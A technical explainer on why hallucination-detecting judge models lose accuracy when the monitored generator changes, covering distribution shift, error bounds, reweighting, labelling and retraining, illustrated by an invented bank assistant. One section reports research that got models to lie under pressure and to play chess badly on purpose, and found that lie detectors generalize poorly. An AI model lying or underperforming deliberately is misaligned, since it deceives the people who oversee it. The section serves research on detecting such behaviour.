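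In label shift, the error rate p(y) changes, but wrong and correct answers each look the same as before. A stronger generator might make the same kinds of mistake in 2% of its answers instead of 10%. A judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones would keep those rates, but its precision would fall from 44% to 12.5%.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same answer gets a different label. Suppose the new generator often adds true background facts that aren't in the rulebook, and the bank decides to allow this. These answers used to count as unsupported and now count as correct, but a judge trained on the old labels will keep flagging them.

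Label shift alone can make a detector seem to fail. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned the cut-offs of six detection methods on one subject area and tested them on others. Hallucinations appeared in 93% of the scientific answers but only 2.5% of the common-sense ones. Cut-offs from areas with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such areas, but only 0.06 on common sense. A detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific area and 0.05 on common sense, so these figures mostly reflect how common hallucinations were in each area.

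If the rules for labelling stay fixed, a new generator causes no concept shift in the full text. But a detector reduces the text to a limited set of features, and the relation between those features and the label can change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is a stronger sign of pneumonia during an outbreak than at other times. Similarly, a detector may have learned that answers sharing few words with the rulebook are usually wrong. If the new generator rephrases rules freely and accurately, low overlap is no longer a sign of error. A similar change may explain why several of the signals in Singh and colleagues' detector reversed direction when they moved to longer documents.

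### When the mix of errors changes

A judge's detection rate can also fall because crude errors become a smaller share of all errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of crude errors, such as a deadline that contradicts the rulebook, and 30% of coherent ones, such as an answer that overlooks an exception but is otherwise correctly reasoned. If crude errors make up 80% of the old generator's errors but only 20% of the new one's, and the rest are coherent, the detection rate falls from 78% to 42%.

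| | Old generator: errors | Caught | New generator: errors | Caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crude | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Coherent | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

The detection rate falls from 78% to 42%, which could happen even if both generators wrote one polite paragraph of the same length, in the same vocabulary. The wrong answers themselves are different, so this is not label shift and could happen even if the error rate stayed the same.

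### Why the answers need not be indistinguishable

If the two generators' answers had identical distributions, the old test results would carry over. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a way to check this without knowing which answers are wrong. The bank would give both generators the same questions and passages, train a classifier on half of the answers to guess which model wrote each one, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are identical, the classifier can only guess, and with 400 answers in the second half it would have less than a 5% chance of scoring above about 54%.

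Almost any two models from different developers would fail this test. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers, a classifier choosing among all five identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers choosing between two models were right 97.2% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the pair.

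Much of the difference is in wording and layout. The classifier reached 88.9% accuracy after Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when it was given only formatting such as headings and bullet points. ChatGPT tended to use words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The content differed too, since accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers and 58.1% after it had summarised them.

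Related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, classification accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%. Training on the same text also makes models' outputs more similar. After Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. The two models may still have learned different facts and made different mistakes.

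These differences in style don't always hurt a detector. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B appear both in this study and in the transfer test by Obeso and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' classifiers could tell any two of them apart at least 97.8% of the time, yet in the transfer test, probes trained on one model's answers usually did almost as well on another's. The two studies used different prompts, but the models were probably still distinguishable in the transfer test, since the classifiers also worked well on prompts from other datasets.

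Passing the test would not be reassuring either. Suppose both generators are wrong 5% of the time, their correct answers are indistinguishable, and their errors are completely different. Even a perfect classifier could only guess which generator wrote each correct answer, so its accuracy would be 52.5%. In a test with 400 answers, that is well within the range of chance. The bank would conclude that nothing had changed, even though every error was of a new kind.

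Identical distributions are therefore the wrong requirement. If s(x) is the detector's score and t the cut-off, then

detection rate = P(s(x) ≥ t | wrong)

false-alarm rate = P(s(x) ≥ t | correct)

Both rates carry over at every cut-off if the two generators' wrong answers have the same distribution of scores and their correct answers do too. The texts can differ in any way that doesn't affect the scores. Detection depends mostly on whether the two generators' errors are similar in the features that the detector uses.

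### A guarantee that is rarely tight enough

Learning theory offers a limit on how badly a detector can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any detector h in a family of possible detectors,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

plus a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled answers grows. Here ε is the share of answers that a detector classifies wrongly, d measures how far apart the old and new answers are, and λ is the error of the best single detector in the family, added up over both generators.

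The distance d depends on how much any two detectors in the family, h and h′, can disagree:

d = 2 · max |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|

If two detectors disagree on 5% of the old answers and 45% of the new ones, d is at least 0.8. Calculating disagreement requires no labels.

The proof compares h with the best joint detector, h*. On the new answers, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the new answers than on the old ones. On the old answers, it is at most the sum of their error rates, because the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound. If the old error is 0.12, ½d is 0.05 and λ is 0.06, the error on the new answers is at most 0.23.

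In practice d is usually far too large for this. Ben-David and colleagues show that a classifier trained to tell the two sets of answers apart can be used to estimate a lower bound on d. With equal numbers of answers from each model and a classifier error rate of c, the estimate is 2(1 − 2c). Sun and colleagues' classifier confused ChatGPT and DeepSeek only 2.8% of the time, so ½d is at least 0.94. For a detector from an equally flexible family, the theorem's upper bound on the error would therefore be above 94%.

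Ben-David and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained classifiers on other types of Amazon review and used them to recognise whether clothing reviews were positive. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the error bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing. The estimated distances still tracked each classifier's error on clothing reviews, so they may help in choosing between training sets.

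λ is also hard to estimate, because doing so requires labels for the new answers. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and treat λ as negligible for reviews, where praise uses similar words whatever the product. That assumption is less safe for a small judge, because λ will be large if no detector of its size can recognise the new generator's coherent errors. λ therefore includes any capability gap, which cannot be measured from unlabelled answers.

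The bound also limits overall error, which is a poor measure of detection when wrong answers are rare. If 5% of the bank's answers are wrong, a judge whose error rate is proven to be at most 6% could still miss every one of them.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer a tighter alternative. The original bound allows for the worst pair of detectors in the family, so it is useless whenever a classifier can separate the two datasets perfectly. They consider only the detector in use, and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. If the critic can't disagree much on the new data, they take this as evidence that the detector is still accurate there.

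They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. When they left out classifiers trained to hide the difference between old and new data, one version of the bound held every time but differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version held in 99% of cases and differed by 15 points. Four methods that estimate the error without a guarantee came within 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases.

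A margin of 15 points is too wide for a judge that has to find errors in 5% of answers. The method also assumes that the critic finds enough disagreement. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a poorly trained critic can produce a bound that looks tighter but is invalid. Rosenfeld and Garg state that no method can bound the error on new data without assumptions.

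### Reweighting old test results

Importance weighting tries to estimate the result on new answers from labelled old ones. Each old answer gets a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

An answer that the new generator is four times as likely to produce counts four times. With n labelled old answers, the estimated error is

ε_new(h) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 1 if the detector classifies the answer wrongly and 0 otherwise. The method assumes covariate shift, so an answer with the same x must have the same chance of being wrong.

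The same idea works for the detection rate. Suppose the bank has 1,000 labelled errors from the old generator, 800 crude and 200 coherent. To match the new 20/80 mix, each crude error gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each coherent one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the detector caught 720 crude errors and 60 coherent ones, the weighted detection rate is (0.25 × 720 + 4 × 60) / 1,000 = 42%, the correct rate for the new mix.

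Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few examples. The usual measure of this loss, which *JAWS* (2022) also uses, is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

As *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) notes, n_eff equals the full sample size if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single example has all the weight. For the bank, n_eff is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308, so the 1,000 old errors provide roughly as much information as 308 errors from the new mix.

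One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the large weights most. With a power of one half, the weights become 0.5 and 2 and the effective sample size rises to 640. The estimated detection rate is then more stable, but at 60% it is well above the true 42%.

The example assumes that the bank knows the new mix of errors, which it can learn only by labelling new answers. Without labels, the bank could train a classifier to tell the two generators' answers apart and use its output to weight the old answers. If the classifier gives an old answer a 90% chance of coming from the new generator, that answer's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. However, the classifier would probably rely on style, so old answers that begin with a phrase common in the new generator's answers would get large weights, whether or not they contained the kind of error the new generator tends to make.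 When a classifier separates the two generators almost perfectly, as in Sun and colleagues' study, nearly all old answers get weights close to zero and a few dominate the estimate.

The method fails when the new generator makes errors that never occur in the old data. The formula divides by zero, and no weight on the old answers can make up for the missing ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the estimate becomes unstable even when such errors are present but very rare in the old data. If 20% of the new generator's errors are of a kind absent from the old data and the detector catches 42% of the rest, its overall detection rate could be anywhere from 34% to 54%, depending on how many of the new kind it catches.

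Even when two generators differ little overall, some weights can be very large. If a type of error occurs in 1 of 10,000 old answers and 2% of new ones, the distributions may differ by only about two percentage points in total, but the weight for that error is 200. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives a mathematical example where the overall difference stays stable while the largest weight grows without limit. Weights learned from realistically sized samples can then be badly wrong.

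### Other tests on unlabelled answers

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average features of two sets of text:

MMD = ‖E_old[φ(x)] − E_new[φ(x)]‖²

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers, and E is the average. The result depends on the choice of φ. If the only feature were whether an answer is wrong, two generators that each had an error rate of 10% would have an MMD of zero, even if they made different mistakes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out this weakness of coarse features.

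For their own test, Gao and colleagues compared texts position by position and counted matches. They asked 13 models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages and drew an average of ten continuations per passage from each model. In their simulations, the test detected every swap of one model for another except some within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. The earlier figure for commercial Llama services comes from this test.

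The bank can use a test of this kind to detect that its provider has changed the generator, but it learns little about the judge that way. An extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word and destroys most of the matches, whereas a wrong deadline changes only one or two positions. Differences in serving software can also affect the result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the distance could be large between two copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable provider. For smaller models, the test rarely detected a switch to a version with less precise weights.

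The bank can make a more relevant comparison by running the judge on unlabelled answers from both generators and comparing the two distributions of scores. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distributions' cumulative curves. This comparison ignores differences in style that don't affect the judge's scores. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested several ways of detecting changes in image data and found that comparing the outputs of an existing classifier worked best overall.

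Under label shift, the scores even reveal the new error rate. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and r the error rate, the share of answers that the judge flags is Dr + F(1 − r). Therefore

r = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

This is the simplest case of a method by Lipton and colleagues. They prove that it works if the new wrong answers look like the old wrong answers and the new correct answers look like the old correct answers.

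The estimate can be badly wrong when the mix of errors changes. Suppose the judge has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and its detection rate has fallen from 78% to 42%, as in the earlier example. The new generator gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. The judge flags 21 of these and 95 correct answers, or 11.6% of all answers. If the bank still assumes a detection rate of 78%, the formula gives an error rate of 2.4%. The bank would then expect the judge to miss about 5 errors, but it actually misses 29. A lower false-alarm rate, which Zhou and colleagues found with stronger generators, would push the estimate down further.

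A fall in the share of flagged answers may therefore mean that the generator has improved, that the judge is missing more errors, or both. In the worst case, the new errors receive the same scores as correct answers, so comparing scores cannot reveal them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reducing data to a few numbers can hide a change, but expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately. That seems too optimistic for hallucinations, because an improving generator tends to stop making obvious errors before it stops making ones that look like correct answers.

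### Whether different models make similar errors

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that both erred would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random, but they agreed substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or of similar size, and especially between accurate models. The highest rates can reflect shared origins. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a vision model built on it chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong.

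This suggests that errors from another strong model would train the bank's judge better than errors from a weak one. But faulty answer keys, which may also have affected Zhou and colleagues' study, could produce part of this pattern. Two models that choose the same option may also explain it differently, and a judge reads the explanation as well as the answer.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares errors on the features that a detector uses. It subtracts the average hidden state for correct answers from the average for hallucinated ones and treats the result as a direction. A detector that uses only this direction captures most of the available signal, and removing the direction reduces detection to chance. The directions were largely similar within a dataset but almost unrelated between datasets, so a detector that uses the direction from one dataset would pick up little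 of the signal in another.

The paper attributes this to different types of hallucination. It also considers whether the directions reflect prompt templates, formatting or labelling rules, but argues that the much greater similarity within datasets favours its explanation. That argument is weak because answers in the same dataset usually share those features. A better test would keep the questions, format and labelling rules fixed and compare different types of error.

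### What can be checked without labels

The bank can learn some of what it needs from unlabelled answers, but not the judge's detection rate.

| What the bank wants to know | What it needs from the new generator |
|---|---|
| Do the two generators write differently? | Unlabelled answers to the same questions |
| Has the distribution of the judge's scores changed? | Unlabelled answers |
| Are some answers unlike any in the training data? | Unlabelled answers, though these do not show which are wrong |
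| Has the error rate changed? | Unlabelled answers if the detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged; otherwise labelled ones |
| Has the false-alarm rate changed? | Labelled correct answers |
| Has the detection rate changed? | Labelled wrong answers |
| Do the labelling rules differ? | The same answers labelled under both sets of rules |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest first checking the existing model's accuracy on the answers that a classifier most confidently identifies as new data. For a judge, this could waste effort on answers that are unusual only in style. A classifier given only the judge's own features would be better at choosing answers to check. Answers chosen by either classifier can reveal a problem, but estimating the overall detection rate requires a random sample.

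The sample doesn't have to be huge if the drop is large. If the judge caught 13 of 30 wrong answers from the new generator, its detection rate would probably be between about 27% and 61%, clearly below the old 78%. If 5% of the generator's answers were wrong, the bank would have to label about 600 random answers to find those 30.

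## Training the detector on the target system's own outputs

The bank can use labelled answers both to measure how well its judge works and to improve it, by training the judge on errors from the bank's own assistant instead of errors from other models. The bank samples real questions, records the assistant's answers and the evidence behind them, and labels the answers. It then splits the labelled answers by question and date, trains and calibrates the judge, and tests it on the newest answers.

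### Recording what the system did

The best questions are ones employees have actually asked. Developers tend to invent clear questions that a single rule answers, while employees leave out details, ask two things at once or ask about matters the rulebook doesn't cover. A random sample of logged questions contains each kind in its usual proportion. Before launch there are no logs, so a small trial with employees is a better source than invented questions.

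For each question, the bank should save the answer, the exact passages the generator received, the date and the model version. If it saves only the answer and repeats the search when labelling begins, the search may return rules that have changed since the answer was given. Suppose the assistant correctly gave a 10-day deadline in March and the bank extended it to 15 days in May. Someone labelling the answer in June would mark it as wrong.

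The exact passages also matter if the system shortens them to fit the generator's input. If the cut text contained an exception, the answer may miss it and be wrong for the employee, even though it is faithful to the passages the generator received. A judge given only the shortened passages can't detect this error, so a "wrong" label would train it to guess.

### Labelling the answers

People can compare an answer with the rulebook and explain what is wrong with it, but they are slow and often disagree. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues studied conversations in which a model's mistake could cause serious harm in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). In a summary of that work, McKenzie and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with one another on 77.6% of labels and with GPT-4o on 86.7%. The bank should therefore have two people label some of the same answers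 and use their disagreements to make the labeling rules more exact. For example, the rules must settle whether an answer about the gift deadline is wrong if it leaves out the duty to keep the receipt.

A stronger model with a search tool can label answers much faster than people, but when errors are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real errors it catches. In Obeso and colleagues' audit, Claude caught about 81% of inserted errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of unchanged details. If those rates held for whole answers, and 500 of 25,000 answers were wrong, Claude would flag about 4,300 answers, of which only about 400 would be wrong. A judge trained on these labels would mostly learn to predict what Claude flags. People could remove the false alarms by checking the 4,300 flagged answers, which is about a sixth of the work of labelling all 25,000, but they would not find the 100 or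 so errors that Claude missed.

Programs can label some errors exactly, for example by comparing a stated deadline with a database, checking that a cited rule exists or running generated code against tests. But a simple program might mark "two weeks" as wrong when the rule allows 10 working days, and one that checks only the final answer to a calculation will pass faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Programs also catch only the errors someone thought to check for.

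If the labelling model overlooks the same things as the target system, the judge learns to overlook them too. Suppose the target system makes 500 errors, and in 200 of them it overlooks an exception that the labelling model also overlooks. Those 200 answers enter the training data as correct, so training penalises the judge for flagging them. If the same model labels the test data, the test won't reveal the problem. A judge that catches 270 of the other 300 errors and none of these 200 has a measured detection rate of 90% but a true rate of 54%. If a better judge caught some of the 200, those catches would be counted as false alarms.

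Agreement among several labelling models does not rule this out. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as judges of whether another model had lied. In cases involving games, each model agreed with the majority verdict at least 95% of the time, but the majority agreed with a human annotator on only 6 of 10 cases. The sample is tiny, and the human may have been wrong in some cases, but the result shows how models can agree with one another more than with a person.

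The bank can reduce the risk by choosing a labelling model from a different developer than the generator's. It can also give the labeller information that the generator lacked, such as the full text of the rule or an expert's answer. The most direct check is a human review of a random sample of the answers the labeller passed, but this finds errors slowly. In the example, 200 errors are among 24,700 passed answers, so a review of 500 would find about four.

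### Finding enough errors

At a 2% error rate, the bank must label about 25,000 answers to find 500 wrong ones (500 ÷ 0.02). If a person takes five minutes per answer, the labelling takes nearly 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Other ways of getting errors are easier, but they change the kind of errors the judge learns from. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify hallucination benchmarks by whether their errors arose naturally, arose under deliberately arranged conditions, or were constructed. Training data can be classified the same way.

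One way to collect more errors is to ask harder questions. If the assistant wrongly answers 10% of questions that combine several rules, 5,000 labelled answers yield 500 errors. But the judge may then learn to flag any answer that combines rules. To prevent this, the bank can ask each question several times and keep one correct and one wrong answer, so that the judge can't predict the label from the question alone. However, this selects errors that the assistant makes only some of the time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that wrong answers a model repeats are harder to detect than ones that vary, so the paired data would lack some of the hardest cases.

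Planted errors take even less work to produce. Another model takes a correct answer and changes "10 working days" to "15", which gives the bank a wrong answer and the exact location of the error. But the edited answer is wrong in only one number, whereas a generator that misread the rule would probably base its whole answer on the misreading. The judge may also learn to recognise the editing model's wording. Having the same model reword correct answers without changing their meaning makes that cue less useful.

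In *HalluPeer*, a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 real errors in 1,161 conference reviews. With so few errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, so only about 7% of its flags were right. The errors came from reviewers rather than a particular generator, so the result provides little evidence of how well planted errors can stand in for a target system's own.

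The bank can also use its existing judge to choose which answers to label. Suppose the judge detects 42% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. At a 2% error rate, about 7.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, so people need to label only about 6,300 of them to find 500 errors. But the new data then contains only errors that the old judge could already catch.

Labelling some of the passed answers as well fixes this with a moderate amount of extra work. To get 6,300 flagged answers, the judge must check about 59,500, and it will miss about 690 errors among the 53,200 it passes. If people label a random tenth of the passed answers, they find about 69 of the missed errors. The total is about 11,650 labels, less than half of the original 25,000. Counting each label from the passed answers ten times restores the true proportions but makes the estimate less precise, as any large weights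 do.

### Splitting, training and testing

All answers to the same question, including reworded versions of it, should go into the same split of the data. Otherwise the judge can do well on the test by remembering which answer was right. The oldest answers should be used for training, later ones for calibration and the newest for testing, because in use the judge will always face questions asked after it was trained. Some questions recur every month, and leaving them out would make the test harder than real use. The bank can include them in the test but report their results separately.

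The proportion of errors in the training data affects how readily the judge flags answers. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors that mark which words in an answer are wrong. One was trained on PsiloQA, which Itkin noted has a high density of errors. Its F1 was 0.56 on a dataset with many errors but 0.07 on RAGTruth's questions, where about 4% of the words are wrong. Rare errors lower any detector's F1, but GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.60 on the same questions. Huang and Lane conclude that the PsiloQA detector flags too much.

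Training on equal numbers of wrong and correct answers therefore distorts the scores, even if it helps the judge to learn. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, 20% of answers with a score of 0.2 are really wrong. If half of the training answers were wrong but only 2% are in use, the correction is

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × 0.02/0.98

where p is the judge's score. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the correction lowers to about 0.18 to 1, a 16% chance that the answer is wrong. This works only if the wrong answers in training resemble those in use, and likewise for the correct ones. The bank should check it on a separate random sample with the natural error rate.

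The final test also needs a random sample of the newest answers. At a 2% error rate, the sample needs about 2,500 answers to include 50 errors. If the developers change the judge because of the results, they need new answers for the next test.

### TokenHD and an unfamiliar generator

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this procedure for mathematics. Their TokenHD detectors have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and score every token of a solution. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each training problem, and four other models marked the passages they judged wrong. Min and colleagues combined these marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed most closely with labels from stronger models. The weighted marks had an F1 of 78 out of 100 against those labels, compared with 60 when all four models counted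 equally.

After filtering, about 49,000 solutions remained. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could identify wrong solutions without reading them, which the bank cannot do. They discarded wrong solutions in which the four models found no error. This kept false labels out of the training data, but it also removed the errors that were hardest to see. The test has a similar gap because it includes wrong solutions only if GPT-5 or o3 located the error. OpenAI made both of these models, the generator and two of the four models that labelled the training data, so they may share blind spots. Human raters gave the test labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, though another language model helped them.

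The largest detector had an F1 of 64.6 for identifying incorrect tokens in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to Math-500, a standard test set. It also performed well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which contributed training data, but its F1 was only 41.4 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Min and colleagues then retrained the detector with additional data, consisting of Gemini's mathematical solutions and code written by both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini.

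| Test outputs | F1, original training data | F1, with added data |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (Code-Elo) | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code (Code-Elo) | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | 27.6 | 56.8 |

The added data helped greatly with code but hardly at all with Gemini's mathematics. The gain on GPT-4o-mini's code must come mostly from training on the new task, since the detector's earlier training data already included that generator's outputs. Some of the gain on code may also come from the detector flagging more tokens in general, as the share it flagged in Gemini's correct Code-Elo solutions rose from about 5% to 9%.

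The result for Gemini's mathematics is more worrying for the bank, because it suggests that training on a new generator's outputs may not be enough. Gemini's errors may be too hard for a model of this size to recognise. Other possible causes are faulty labels and too little Gemini data.

Min and colleagues also tried training separate detectors for mathematics and code and merging their weights, which takes less compute than retraining on the mixed data. The merged detectors did almost as well as the retrained ones on Gemini's Code-Elo solutions, with F1 scores of 65 to 67. They did clearly worse on Gemini's mathematics, where their F1 scores fell to between 32 and 34 and they wrongly flagged 19% to 73% of the tokens in correct solutions.

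### How few examples can help

A team that can't label thousands of answers may still benefit from labelling a few hundred. *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (Belikova, Polev and colleagues, 2025) used an arrangement much like the bank's. According to the conference poster, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters processed them together with their sources. The researchers reduced each open model's activations to at most about 500 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. The table shows AUROC by the number of labelled answers.

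| Labelled answers | EManual (device manuals) | ExpertQA (expert questions) | RAGTruth (questions) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | not tested |

Belikova and colleagues recommend starting with 250 examples. That was enough to beat a simply prompted GPT-4o on ExpertQA (0.74) and RAGTruth (0.70), but not on EManual (0.62), which is the closest of the three to a company rulebook. RAGAS, a more elaborate method that also used GPT-4o, scored 0.82 to 0.84 on all three. GPT-4 labelled EManual and ExpertQA, so those results partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

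The number of wrong answers in the labelled set matters more than the total number of answers. If 2% of the bank's answers were wrong, labelling 250 at random would yield about five errors, far too few to train on.

The same caution applies to the results of McKenzie and colleagues, who trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on about 8,000 conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested it on existing datasets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. But half of the added examples were high-stakes. If 2% of the bank's answers contain hallucinations, it would have to label about 800 answers to find the 16 hallucinations needed to match the smaller set, and about 6,400 to find the 128 needed to match the larger one.

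Detecting a high-stakes conversation is also different from, and probably easier than, detecting a hallucination, which may depend on one number in the reply. A question about a medical emergency is high-stakes whatever the reply. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o interprets "high-stakes" in each dataset. Starting from the invented conversations and then adding target examples worked better than using target examples alone, even with 256 of them. This may also hold for the bank, so the old training data may still be worth keeping.

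### Small models that imitate the generator

Another approach needs no labels marking answers as right or wrong. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce DisAAD, which trains a small proxy to imitate a closed model and then uses the proxy's uncertainty to judge the closed model's answers. They put 100 prompts to the closed model 15 times each. For each prompt, they kept one answer generated with almost no randomness and nine others chosen for their similarity to it. They trained the proxy, a Llama model with three billion parameters, to write similar answers, while training a second model to tell the proxy's answers from the originals. To check a new answer, they ran it through the proxy and measured how uncertain the proxy was about each token.

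Training the proxy to imitate the generator improved detection only slightly. On GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.778 with the original Llama model to 0.808 after training. The gains for two other generators were 0.021 and 0.025. Half of the training prompts came from the dataset used for testing, which may have helped. When the generator was Llama 2 70B, the three-billion-parameter proxy scored higher than an eight-billion-parameter one (0.802 versus 0.780). Cui and colleagues suggest that larger models are more overconfident.

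The labels in this test were crude. An answer counted as correct if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer passed a cut-off. "Within 15 working days" is very similar to "within 10 working days", so this measure could easily miss the kind of error that matters most to the bank.

A more basic problem is that a proxy that imitates the generator well also reproduces its mistakes. If the bank's assistant always gives the 15-day deadline, the proxy will learn to assign that answer high probability. Choosing the most similar answers for training makes this worse because it favours consistent answers, whether right or wrong. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* presents a related small model that predicts how much the generator's answers would vary in meaning before the generator writes anything. This avoids repeated sampling but would also miss consistent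 errors.

### Training on a model's own lies

Research on lie detection suggests limits to what training on a system's own outputs can achieve. Earlier lie detectors often failed on new kinds of lie, and one proposed reason was that researchers had trained them on lies the model had not produced itself. Hopkins and colleagues, in work partly done at Anthropic, tested this by getting open models to lie in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They then trained Gemma 3 models to recognise half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

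AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than a prompt without training, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Detection carried over mainly between similar settings. For example, training on one kind of denied ability helped detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

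Training on a model's own lies was therefore not enough to make a detector generalize. It may still have helped, but Hopkins and colleagues did not report a matched comparison with detectors trained only on other models' lies. The labels were also uncertain, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. For the bank, training on the assistant's own outputs won't make up for kinds of error missing from the training data. A judge trained on the assistant's wrong deadlines may still miss cases where the assistant overlooks an exception.

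The study's figures should not be applied to hallucinations, because its labelling rules exclude honest mistakes. A lie contradicts what the model says when it is not under pressure, whereas an assistant that hallucinates a deadline may give the same one however the employee asks. A lie detector can look for signs that a model is contradicting itself, but an honest mistake may not leave any. A judge with the rulebook has evidence of the error that a lie detector usually lacks.

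### Separating mismatch from a capability gap

In this invented example, the bank can use labelled answers from the target system to test why its small judge fails. It first retrains that judge on the new answers, then trains a larger judge on the same data. It measures each judge on the newest answers, with the cut-off set to give a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Training data | Detection rate |
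|---|---|---:|
| Small | Old generator's answers | 42% |
| Small | Target system's answers | 60% |
| Large | Target system's answers | 75% |

Retraining raises the small judge's score by 18 points, which suggests that mismatch caused part of its errors. A larger judge trained on the same data scores another 15 points higher, which suggests a capability gap too. If the small judge had reached 74% after retraining, there would be little reason to pay for a larger one. If it had stayed at 43% while the larger one reached 75%, collecting more answers to train the small judge would probably be a waste.

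Three further training runs would make these conclusions more reliable. The bank should train the small judge on the same number of old answers, to check whether it improved only because it had more data. It should also train the small judge on half of the new answers. If adding the other half still improves it greatly, the small judge may need more examples rather than more parameters. The bank should then train the larger judge on the old answers. If that judge already detects 73% of the target system's errors, the mismatch mainly hurts small judges, and the bank could avoid much of the labelling by using a larger one.

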